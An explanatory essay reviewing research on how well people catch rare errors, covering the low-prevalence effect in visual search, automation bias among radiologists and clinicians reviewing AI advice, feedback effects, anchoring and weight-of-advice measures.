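Making people slow down does not solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. The only one that helped people detect more rare targets was adding short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it mainly made people more willing to report a target.

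*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* argues that early stopping does not explain the effect in dynamic search, where the display changes as people look.

Some misses are slips of the finger. Someone who has pressed "absent" 200 times in a row may press it again just as she notices the target. In Kunar and colleagues' first experiment, 24 volunteers looked for one particular cancer that the researchers had pasted onto real breast scans, and they could correct an answer on the next image. When 2% of the scans contained the cancer, the volunteers missed 18.5% of the cancers before corrections and 10.2% after. When half of the scans contained it, they missed 0.7% after corrections. Slips therefore accounted for almost half of the misses at low prevalence, but even after corrections, volunteers missed a much larger share of the cancers when they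 were rare.

### Rare cancers and computer prompts

In their second experiment, Kunar and colleagues added a computer aid that drew a red box on some scans. Of the scans with cancer, 60% had a box around the tumour, 20% had a box in the wrong place and 20% had no box. The researchers told 24 new volunteers that the box would probably mark the cancer if there was one, but that it could be wrong or absent. The table shows the share of cancers that volunteers missed in each experiment.

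| | Cancer in 50% of scans | Cancer in 2% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no computer aid | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on a scan with cancer | 1.7% | 25.8% |

When cancers were rare, volunteers missed about a quarter of those the aid left unmarked, compared with a tenth in the experiment that had no aid. The aid's correct boxes around other cancers helped, but not enough to make up for this. Across all scans with cancer, volunteers with the aid missed about 11.5%, slightly more than those without it.

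If volunteers behaved the same way, an aid that correctly boxed at least about 77% of cancers and left the rest unmarked would reduce the total number of misses. But people might rely more on a better aid and miss even more of the cancers it left unmarked. The comparison between the experiments is also imperfect because the volunteers were different people, and those with the aid read 5,000 low-prevalence scans instead of 1,000, so boredom may have added to their misses.

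Some of the extra misses on unmarked scans were also reasonable. In the low-prevalence condition, 2% of all scans contained a cancer, but the rate was 6.4% among scans with a box and only 0.5% among those without one. The formula therefore gives a stricter criterion for unmarked scans. Any useful aid makes targets even rarer in the cases it passes, because it concentrates them in the cases it flags.

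This argument is weaker for scans with a box in the wrong place. Cancer was most likely on these scans, yet volunteers still missed more cancers than they did without the aid.

Later experiments made the task harder by asking volunteers to find any of eight growths, four cancerous and four benign. Volunteers now missed about a quarter of the cancers when the aid's box was in the wrong place, whether growths appeared in half of the scans or in only 4%. So in a difficult task, wrong prompts can cause misses even when targets are common. Even when volunteers found a cancer outside the box, they correctly called it cancerous only 60% of the time, compared with 74% when there was no box.

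The volunteers were not radiologists, nothing serious depended on their answers, and they typically spent only a second or two on each scan. But radiologists may be affected too. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time.

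### Rare targets and rare AI errors

Cancers were rare in Kunar's second experiment, but the aid's errors were not, since it failed to mark 40% of the cancers correctly. When an AI is highly accurate, its errors are rare too. Suppose 1,000 scans include eight cancers and the AI finds seven of them. A radiologist searching for cancer has eight targets, but a radiologist checking for the AI's errors has only one. In some work, such as checking an AI's summary of a patient's file, the AI's errors are the only targets.

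Researchers know much less about rare AI errors than about rare targets, partly because experiments on them take so long. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, each participant would have to review 20,000 outputs to see 20 errors. Kunar and colleagues needed 5,000 scans per person to include 20 unmarked cancers. Experimenters usually avoid this by making the AI err far more often than a real system would, as Beck and colleagues did with their emissions figures. In studies of real work, missed errors are hard to count because nobody has a list of them. A missed breast cancer may not be found until the next screening, up to three years later.

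Researchers at the Visual Attention Lab of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston ran an experiment close to this question. According to the registry entry, reproduced in PlainTrial's *Project 3 Example*, they simulated an AI acting as a second reader and varied how common the targets were, which is not the same as making the AI's errors rare. The entry lists it as completed, with a planned 12 participants, but the study's results do not appear to be public.

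Some findings about rare targets probably also apply to rare AI errors. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct outputs has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, so she should demand stronger evidence before objecting to it.

How rare each kind of error is may also matter. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain some of the gap.

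If reviewers behave like these players, an AI's overall error rate understates the problem. A system that is wrong 1% of the time, in 20 equally common ways, makes each kind of error once in 2,000 outputs. Reviewers might learn to spot its familiar mistakes and still miss an unfamiliar one, because practice on one kind of error may not help much with another. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that adding known targets to a search mainly helped people find targets of the same kind.

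Other findings from visual search may not apply to reviewing AI output. A searcher usually knows what a gun or a tumour looks like, but a wrong sentence in a summary can look exactly like a correct one. Unlike someone searching an unmarked picture, the reviewer also sees the AI's answer, which gives her a reason to accept the error.

### Feedback on misses

Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI output often never learn which errors they missed. That gives them no reason to lower their criterion for flagging an error, but the finding suggests it does not necessarily make the prevalence effect worse.

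When people judge one item at a time without feedback, the effect of rarity can disappear or even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces and missed more of the mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. In other experiments, which gave no feedback, people counted more borderline items as targets when targets became rare. Comparing an AI's summary with a file is arguably closer to these tasks than to searching a cluttered picture for a tool. The large effects found in picture searches may therefore overstate how much rarity alone affects someone who reviews text without feedback.

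Feedback that draws attention to misses seems to work differently. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, gave people exaggerated reports of how many cancers they had missed. Caruso and colleagues note that this made people too ready to report cancer, reversing the usual pattern. A reviewer who hears only about her misses could overturn many correct outputs.

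### Attention over a long watch

Long stretches without an error might also wear down a reviewer's attention. In psychologists' vigilance tasks, people watch or listen for occasional signals over a long period, and they usually detect fewer as time passes.

Declining vigilance is a weaker explanation for missed errors in a review queue than it first appears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A radiologist whose attention lapses can look at the scan again, but someone who misses a brief signal has no second chance to see it. Kunar and colleagues cite a study of more than a million women in which radiologists' cancer detection rate did not fall as they spent longer on the task.

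Vigilance research is more relevant to someone who supervises an AI agent while it works. If the agent's actions scroll past and take effect immediately, a supervisor whose attention lapses for a few seconds could miss a harmful one.

### Errors that look right

Rarity increases misses most when errors are also hard to recognise. The table shows the share of errors a reviewer misses as errors become harder to distinguish from correct outputs, assuming that misses and false alarms are equally bad and that she uses the best criterion.

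| Sensitivity (d') | Errors missed when 50% of outputs are wrong | Errors missed when 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 16% | 90% |
| 1 | 31% | Nearly all |

A reviewer with a d' of 1 is useful if half of the outputs are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, her evidence is almost never strong enough to justify an objection, so her best policy is to accept practically everything. She would need better evidence, perhaps from the source, before her review could add much.

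Kunar and colleagues saw a milder version of this pattern when volunteers searched without an aid for several kinds of growth. When growths became rare, the miss rate rose from 2.7% to 8.5% for benign growths, which were easier to see, and from 8.5% to 20% for cancers.

As an AI's errors become rarer, a larger share of them may look plausible to a reviewer. Developers tend to fix obvious mistakes first, because those are the easiest to notice and report.

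### Cases that are hard for both

The AI may also make its errors on the cases that people find hardest. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10 scans out of 1,000, and a radiologist working alone gets 95% of scans right. If the AI's errors were unrelated to how hard a scan is for her, she would catch 9.5 of the 10 on average. But if the 10 scans are mostly blurred images and unusual tumours, she might catch only four of the AI's errors, even if she ignored the AI completely and never lost concentration.

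Shared errors also make agreement between the radiologist and the AI less reassuring. Both are wrong on about one scan in 2,000 in the first case and on six in 1,000 in the second, which is 12 times as many. Such overlap seems likely when developers train an AI on human labels, since it can learn the labelers' mistakes.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* examined what would happen if AI replaced one of the two people who normally read each breast scan. The cancers that people and the AI found overlapped substantially but not completely. One person and the AI together found more cancers than two people did (10.2 per 1,000 women compared with roughly 8.6), but they missed 40 cancers that two people had found, and the researchers classed 35 of those as high risk. A human reader can therefore catch some serious errors that an AI makes,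 although we cannot tell from the overlap how many cancers both would miss.

Cases that are hard for an AI may also be hard for people, which complicates the evidence for automation bias. Reviewers who accept an AI's errors may be unable to recognise them even without the AI. A comparison group that works unaided, like the one in Skitka's flight simulation, shows whether this is the case. Kunar and colleagues instead chose which cancers their simulated AI would leave unmarked. A real AI tends to miss faint cancers, but there was no reason for the unmarked cancers in their study to be fainter than the marked ones. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain why volunteers missed so many more cancers when no box marked them.

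## How often do people follow wrong advice?

In experiments, people follow a machine's wrong advice between a quarter and four-fifths of the time. The range is wide partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers count different things.

The flight simulation described earlier, from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), is still one of the cleanest tests. Students with the aid followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions. They also missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%.

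### What the medical reviews counted

The best-known medical figures come from a review by Goddard and colleagues. They found that in 6% to 11% of cases, clinicians changed a correct decision to a wrong one after receiving advice from decision support. They also estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

These two figures aren't directly comparable. The first is a share of all cases, including the many in which the software was right. The second compares people who received wrong advice with people who received none. Suppose doctors review 1,000 cases and the software is wrong on 100. On their own, the doctors would judge 80 of those 100 correctly. After seeing the software's advice, they change 20 of those 80 to the wrong answer and correct none of their own mistakes.

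| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Negative consultations, as a share of all cases | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Correct judgements given up after wrong advice | 20 of 80 | 25% |
| Wrong advice that ends in a wrong decision | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Rise in the risk of a wrong decision after wrong advice | from 20 to 40 in 100 | 100% |

All four results describe the same doctors. If the software were wrong on only 50 cases and the doctors behaved the same way, the first figure would fall to 1% and the other three would not change. A hospital could therefore reduce its negative consultations by buying better software, even if its doctors became more likely to follow wrong advice.

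A different weakness of the 26% figure is that it depends on how hard the cases are without advice. If 10% of doctors would get a case wrong on their own, a 26% increase raises that to 12.6%. If half would, it raises that to 63%. The students in the flight simulation were about 14 times as likely to miss an event if they had the aid, largely because the events were so easy to notice without it.

The third row is usually the most useful for someone running a review process, because subtracting it from 100% gives the detection rate. These doctors caught 60% of the software's errors. The second row isolates the influence of the advice, but it requires recording people's judgements before they see the advice. Rosbach and colleagues did this in a pathology experiment that also varied time pressure.

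Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared the medical studies with older studies from fields such as aviation, whose participants usually did several tasks at once. They found automation bias in single tasks too, and proposed that it depends on how much mental work it takes to verify the advice. That would help explain why the results below vary so much between tasks.

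### Wrong suggestions on breast scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists with three levels of experience. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for what a scan shows and how suspicious it looks. Each scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

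| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly after a right suggestion | Scans rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to Inside Precision Medicine, still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

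The inexperienced radiologists followed at most four-fifths of the wrong suggestions, since they may have rejected some and then chosen another wrong category.

The radiologists also never read scans without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging reported. The 60-point gap for the inexperienced group therefore combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. For example, if this group would have rated 60% of the scans correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and right suggestions raised it by 20.

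The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right (first column of results), and the differences between them appeared only when the suggestions were wrong. A manager who watches reviewers handle a run of correct outputs would therefore learn very little about which of them can catch an error.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include readings without AI. This is the study mentioned earlier, in which the share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed them. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 scans unaided. Six weeks later they read the same scans with a commercial AI system, which marked any area it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The AI was right about 32 scans (26 with cancer and six without), missed the cancer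 in 14, and marked a harmless area in another 14.

On the 14 healthy scans with false marks, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared) rose from 21% with no advice to 39% with the wrong advice. Automation bias would not predict this improvement.

An example in AuntMinnie suggests how this could happen. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out a suspicious area on a healthy scan when they read it unaided. Only two did so after the AI put three marks on the scan, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The analysis counts a score of 35 as a false alarm, but a score that low may have reassured a reader who was already worried about the scan.

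The readers may instead have become less willing to call any scan suspicious by the second round, which would also explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy scans. The accuracy figures alone can't rule this out, because everyone read without AI first and with AI second. The eye-tracking results count against it. Hall (2026) reported in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' gaze changed only on scans where the AI was wrong, whereas a general change in attitude should have affected their gaze on other scans too.

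The changes in gaze were small. On scans where the AI had missed a cancer, readers paused to look at something 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On healthy scans that the AI had falsely marked, pauses lasted 0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56 without AI. Taib and colleagues interpret the first change as reduced searching and the second as a quicker, more superficial look at the false marks.

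But these drops were only about 6% and 4%, while the share of cancers missed roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%. Attention around the tumours could have dropped much more than the averages show. If it didn't, looking less can explain only a small part of the extra misses, and most must come from changes in where the readers looked or how they judged what they saw.

The readers had little experience with AI, and the study covered only one product. The study was also small, so the drop could easily have been smaller or larger with another ten readers.

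### False marks and missing marks

Experience seems to protect people better against false AI marks than against missing ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 63% of the time without AI and only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the lack of an effect on very experienced readers is quite uncertain.

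Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the AI suggested too high a category, their measure of bias towards the suggestion was more than three times as high for inexperienced radiologists as for very experienced ones.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a false mark directs the reader to a particular spot, and judging whether a spot is dangerous is a skill that improves with years of practice. When a mark is missing, the reader has to keep searching a scan that the AI has in effect passed, and knowing what a tumour looks like does not help someone who has stopped looking for one. Taib's experienced readers coped well with false marks but badly with missing ones.

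However, Taib and colleagues did not test novices, who might have missed even more of the unmarked cancers. Their results show that experience does not fully prevent omission errors, but not whether it reduces them.

### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians respond differently to advice from a machine and advice from a colleague. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who know less about reading X-rays. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays and received a suggested diagnosis for each. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but some physicians read that it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson.

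Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to the physicians' accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this did not affect how well they did. Their stated opinion of the AI was therefore a poor guide to how much they relied on it.

Gaube and colleagues report how many physicians accepted both pieces of wrong advice and how many rejected both. The rest must have accepted one, so we can work out the average.

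| | Accepted both | Accepted one | Rejected both | Average share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28% | 44% | 28% | 50% |
| Other physicians | 42% | 41% | 17% | 62% |

These really are acceptance rates, because a physician who rejected the wrong advice got credit for a correct answer whatever diagnosis she gave instead.

Gaube and colleagues call physicians who accepted both pieces of wrong advice "susceptible" and those who rejected both "critical", but two X-rays may be too few to support these labels. If every radiologist had decided by tossing a coin, 25% would have accepted both, 50% one and 25% neither, which is close to what happened. For the other physicians, with a 62% chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, chance would give 39%, 47% and 14%. The real figures are slightly more spread out than that, so there may be some lasting differences between people,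 but the experiment gives only weak evidence of them. Chance would also explain why none of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who was susceptible.

The mistakes depended a good deal on the X-ray. Physicians' accuracy differed greatly between right and wrong advice in two cases that tested known blind spots, such as the area behind the heart, where they often miss disease even without advice.

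If people follow wrong advice from a colleague just as readily, "automation bias" may be a misleading name for much of what these experiments measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* takes this view and suggests that the problem lies in how clinicians take advice when they are uncertain. Skitka's result doesn't contradict this, because she compared people with and without an aid and didn't test a human adviser. Advice from a colleague still differs in practice from advice from an AI. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at the case themselves before asking a colleague, and that they can talk it over.

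### Advice from language models

*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a randomised trial with a language model. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions.

One randomly chosen group received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases, while the other received the model's unaltered suggestions. Physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately.

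Wrong advice still influenced these physicians despite their training. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. As in Dratsch's experiment, nobody worked without advice, so the difference between the groups includes any benefit from the correct suggestions.

In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 recommendations that a language model had written for fictional patients. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. Although they learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, their trust in the AI fell only slightly over the session.

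These two rates correspond to a d' of about 1, a level of discrimination that is of little use when errors are rare. If an AI were wrong 1% of the time, reviewers with the same rates would catch five of the ten errors in 1,000 recommendations and reject about 163 correct ones.

Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they trusted them less than the correct ones. The physicians in Gaube's study were also less confident in their incorrect diagnoses. People in both studies seem to have sensed that something was wrong, but not strongly enough to object.

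In February 2026, two academics at the Wharton business school coined the term "cognitive surrender" for a possible reason people follow AI. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes their description of a person who "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI’s judgment as their own". A high rate of accepted errors doesn't establish that this has happened, because a nurse may doubt a recommendation and accept it anyway. She might change her mind if she had an easy way to check, whereas someone who has truly surrendered would see no reason to check.

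### When people rely too little

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper and colleagues (2025) tested 223 dermatologists and found that they relied little on AI advice.

People who rely little on an AI are misled less often by its errors, but they also benefit less from its correct answers. Suppose a dermatologist is right about 80% of skin lesions and the AI is right about 95%. If she ignores the AI, its wrong advice never misleads her, but she makes four times as many mistakes as it does. Küper's result is therefore reassuring about over-reliance only if the dermatologists were more accurate than the AI or could tell when it was wrong.

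The study of dermatologists shows that people do not always follow wrong advice. Dermatologists judge lesions by eye every day, so they may have had firm opinions before they considered the AI's answer. In Gaube's study, the internal and emergency physicians were working outside their main expertise, and they accepted more wrong advice than the radiologists did.

### Who is most likely to follow wrong advice?

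Experience in the task usually helps. Very experienced radiologists did better than novices in Dratsch's experiment, and radiologists did better than other physicians in Gaube's. Among Dell'Acqua's recruiters, however, the harm from a better AI was mainly among the more experienced. Experience may help people spot an error without making them look for it. Radiologists in an experiment have been asked to judge every scan, while a recruiter with a stack of CVs and a good AI can accept its recommendations without checking them.

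In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance on its advice, giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task set in a national security context. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so military analysts might behave differently. But if this pattern holds, a short introductory course could make some people more likely to follow wrong advice, by replacing their wariness with more confidence than their knowledge justifies.

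Low confidence is an unreliable sign that a reviewer has made a mistake. People tend to be more confident when they are right, as Gaube's physicians were, but AI advice can weaken that link. In the experiment with difficult eye cases mentioned earlier, clinicians' confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases, according to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*. An organisation that asks reviewers to escalate only the cases they feel unsure about would miss the errors they feel sure about.

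The evidence conflicts on whether people's attitudes to AI predict how often they accept its wrong advice. In Beck's study, online workers who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures, and this result deserves more weight than the others. Choudhury and colleagues found that people who had wanted to use AI in their work trusted its recommendations more, but trust and acceptance did not always go together. In Gaube's experiment, attitudes to AI did not predict who accepted wrong advice.

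Beck's study had over a thousand workers, each of whom judged four wrong figures. Gaube's physicians each saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so even a real link between their attitudes and behaviour would be hard to detect.

### How the error rate in experiments affects the results

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than a highly accurate system would be. It failed on 12% of events in Skitka's simulation, 25% of X-rays in Gaube's study, 30% of test scans in Dratsch's, 47% of scans in Taib's and 52% of recommendations in Choudhury's. Researchers need enough errors to measure how people respond to them, but people may respond differently to the errors of a 99% accurate AI.

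When an AI is more accurate, fewer errors can get through even if the reviewer becomes much worse at catching them. If an AI is wrong on 300 of 1,000 outputs and a reviewer accepts 50% of those errors, 150 get through. If it is wrong on 10 and she accepts 80%, 8 get through. Experiments therefore greatly exaggerate how many wrong outputs a reviewer of an accurate system would approve.

Studies like Taib's probably understate the share of AI errors that a reviewer would approve when errors are rare, because she would have less reason to check or object. Two-thirds of the scans in Taib's study showed cancer, so the readers had good reason to keep searching. In ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer, an unmarked scan would seem much safer.

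People may not adjust to an AI's record as quickly as this argument assumes. Beck's workers were no more careful after three wrong figures in a row, and Choudhury's participants kept accepting wrong recommendations despite constant feedback. If people barely respond to frequent errors over a short session, the high error rate in these experiments may not have made them much more careful. The understatement would then be small at first, and would grow only as reviewers spent weeks or months using a system that was nearly always right.

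Other features of the experiments push the estimates up. Gaube and colleagues had radiologists check that the wrong advice was plausible, while a real system also makes some obvious mistakes. Participants usually had no colleague to ask and no patient who would be harmed. A raffle ticket for a 15-minute survey gives people little reason to be careful. Higher stakes don't guarantee attention, though. The Straits Times mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

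*Black Box Warning* reports that, in the study of heart traces mentioned earlier, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in about a quarter of cases. This figure, which comes from patient care, is lower than most laboratory figures. Clinicians may take more care with real patients. This error may also be relatively easy to spot, because clinicians can see the whole trace and are trained to read it.

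In a direct test, different reviewers would see the same wrong outputs, mixed with either a few correct ones or many. To include Dratsch's 12 wrong suggestions at an error rate of 1%, each radiologist would have to read 1,200 scans. At about 30 seconds per scan, that would take ten hours, which is demanding but possible. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would take 100 hours, and researchers would probably have to run the test inside a working screening service.

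## How does seeing the AI's answer first shift a reviewer's judgement?

The experiments described so far mostly counted whether people accepted or rejected a wrong answer. When the answer is a number, advice can also move a person's judgement part of the way towards it. A pathologist who would have estimated 30% on her own might see an AI's figure of 16% and settle on 23%, halfway between the two.

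Seeing the AI's answer first can pull a reviewer's judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1974, when they showed that even an irrelevant number draws people's later judgements towards it. Any movement towards that number was a mistake. An AI's answer usually contains real information, so some movement is sensible, but it is difficult to work out how much.

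*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) treats anchoring as one facet of automation bias, but it is useful to distinguish the two because an anchor can pull a judgement even when the reviewer looks for her own evidence. The pathologist might start from 16%, see more tumour cells than that figure suggests, and raise her estimate until it seems plausible. If several figures seem plausible, she will probably stop at a lower one than if she had started from 50%. Making her spend longer on the slide might therefore do little to remove the anchor's effect.

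### Weight of advice

Researchers often measure this pull with the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For the pathologist, the weight is (23 − 30) / (16 − 30), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she had ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she had adopted it completely.

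Pathologists really do estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. Rosbach and colleagues use a threshold of 25%, which direct DNA sequencing requires. The pathologist's own estimate was above the threshold, but her final estimate is below it. If the true share is 28%, this is a negative consultation, because she has gone from a correct judgement to a wrong one. That happened even though she moved only halfway towards the AI's estimate. Wrongly placing a sample above the threshold is generally more serious, because a test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation and lead to the wrong treatment.

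The weight of advice doesn't show whether a shift changes the decision about a sample. If the AI's estimate is 16% and the pathologist gives it a weight of 0.5, any first estimate between 25% and 34% will fall below the threshold. A first estimate of 60% would fall by 22 points to 38%, but the sample would still qualify.

The measure also has technical faults. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. When the two are close, small changes produce large weights. If the pathologist says 30%, the AI says 29% and she settles on 27%, her weight of advice is 3. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice. For example, it is −0.5 if the AI says 16% and she raises her estimate from 30% to 37%. Researchers often replace values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which hides cases where reviewers moved away from the advice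 or past it.

Rosbach and colleagues used an alternative measure that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of a person's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's answer. But it ignores the direction of the change, so a pathologist who moves away from the AI to 37% gets the same score (0.25) as one who moves towards it to 26.5%.

In one study, 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, judged 20 images unaided and then again with an AI after a two-week break. In their final answers, their own earlier estimate had an estimated weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. The AI's weight rose when a countdown limited the time for each image.

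However, nobody made the second set of estimates without the AI. People's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, and a pathologist whose first estimate was unusually poor will probably do better on her second attempt. That would bring her closer to a reasonably accurate AI even if she ignored it. Some of the 0.44 may therefore come from looking at the image again rather than from seeing the AI's answer.

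### When moving towards the advice is right

Suppose the pathologist's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The most accurate way to average their estimates is to weight each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. If *H* is the standard deviation of her errors (roughly their typical size) and *A* is the standard deviation of the AI's, then:

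best weight on the AI = *H*² / (*H*² + *A*²)

This is the weight *w* that minimises (1 − *w*)²*H*² + *w*²*A*², the variance of the combined estimate's errors. The table applies it to the pathologist's 30% and the AI's 16%, assuming her typical error is 12 percentage points.

| AI's typical error | Best weight on the AI | Best final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 points | 0.2 | 27.2% |
| 12 points | 0.5 | 23% |
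| 6 points | 0.8 | 18.8% |

Her final estimate of 23% gives the AI's answer the right weight if the AI is as accurate as she is. If the AI's errors are typically half the size of hers, she should have moved further towards its answer. A reviewer who gives an accurate AI a weight of 0.8 could be making the best use of its advice, even if she seems to be deferring blindly.

General practitioners (GPs) in one experiment probably gave an algorithm too little weight. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 GPs to estimate the chance of bowel cancer in 20 fictional patients. The GPs then saw the figure from a real cancer risk calculator and could revise their estimates. On average, their first estimates were 16.5 percentage points from the calculator's figure, and their revised estimates were 10.2 points closer to it.

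The mean weight of advice was 0.54, which is high for this kind of research. In an early set of experiments with advice from other people, it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. But only 12% of the GPs' answers were near the average, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The GPs kept their first estimate in 29% of cases and adopted the calculator's figure in 27%.

Pálfi and colleagues think the best weight to give the calculator was probably close to 1. That seems right for this task, because the case descriptions included little that the calculator didn't already use, so the GPs had almost nothing to add. In a real consultation, the best weight would be lower, because a GP can examine the patient and may have known her for years.

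The GPs also wrote down their own estimates before seeing the calculator's, and a person's own estimate can act as an anchor too. Pálfi and colleagues expect that GPs would end up closer to the calculator's estimate without this step, which is the basic argument for decide-first review.

A weight that is best on average can still lead to a very bad final answer when the AI makes a rare, serious error. Suppose an AI is off by 2 points on 99 images out of 100 and by 40 points on the remaining one. If the pathologist's typical error is still 12 points, the formula gives the AI's answer a weight of about 0.88. On the bad image, her final answer will be about 35 points off even if her own first estimate is exactly right.

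To catch that error, she has to give the AI less weight when something looks wrong. A gap of 40 points is a good warning, since her own errors are rarely that large. The GPs made little use of this warning. They changed their estimates more when the gap was larger, and the proportion of the gap they covered fell only slightly. Pálfi and colleagues welcome this, because advice is most valuable when it overturns a bad judgement. But all the calculator's figures were genuine, so the experiment doesn't show whether the GPs would have resisted a large error.

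### Radiologists against a Bayesian standard

A Bayesian reviewer combines evidence as probability theory requires. If she knows how reliable each piece of evidence is, extra information can't make her less accurate on average, because she can ignore anything unhelpful. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested 227 radiologists against this standard in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*.

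The radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimates of how likely certain conditions were, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists. By this measure, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent. It did harm when it was uncertain, or when the radiologist working alone would have been confident that a condition was absent.

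To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's estimate) + *d* × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A Bayesian calculates this ratio given what she has already seen, and her *b* and *d* both equal 1. The radiologists' *b* was 0.26 and their *d* was 0.88, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight.

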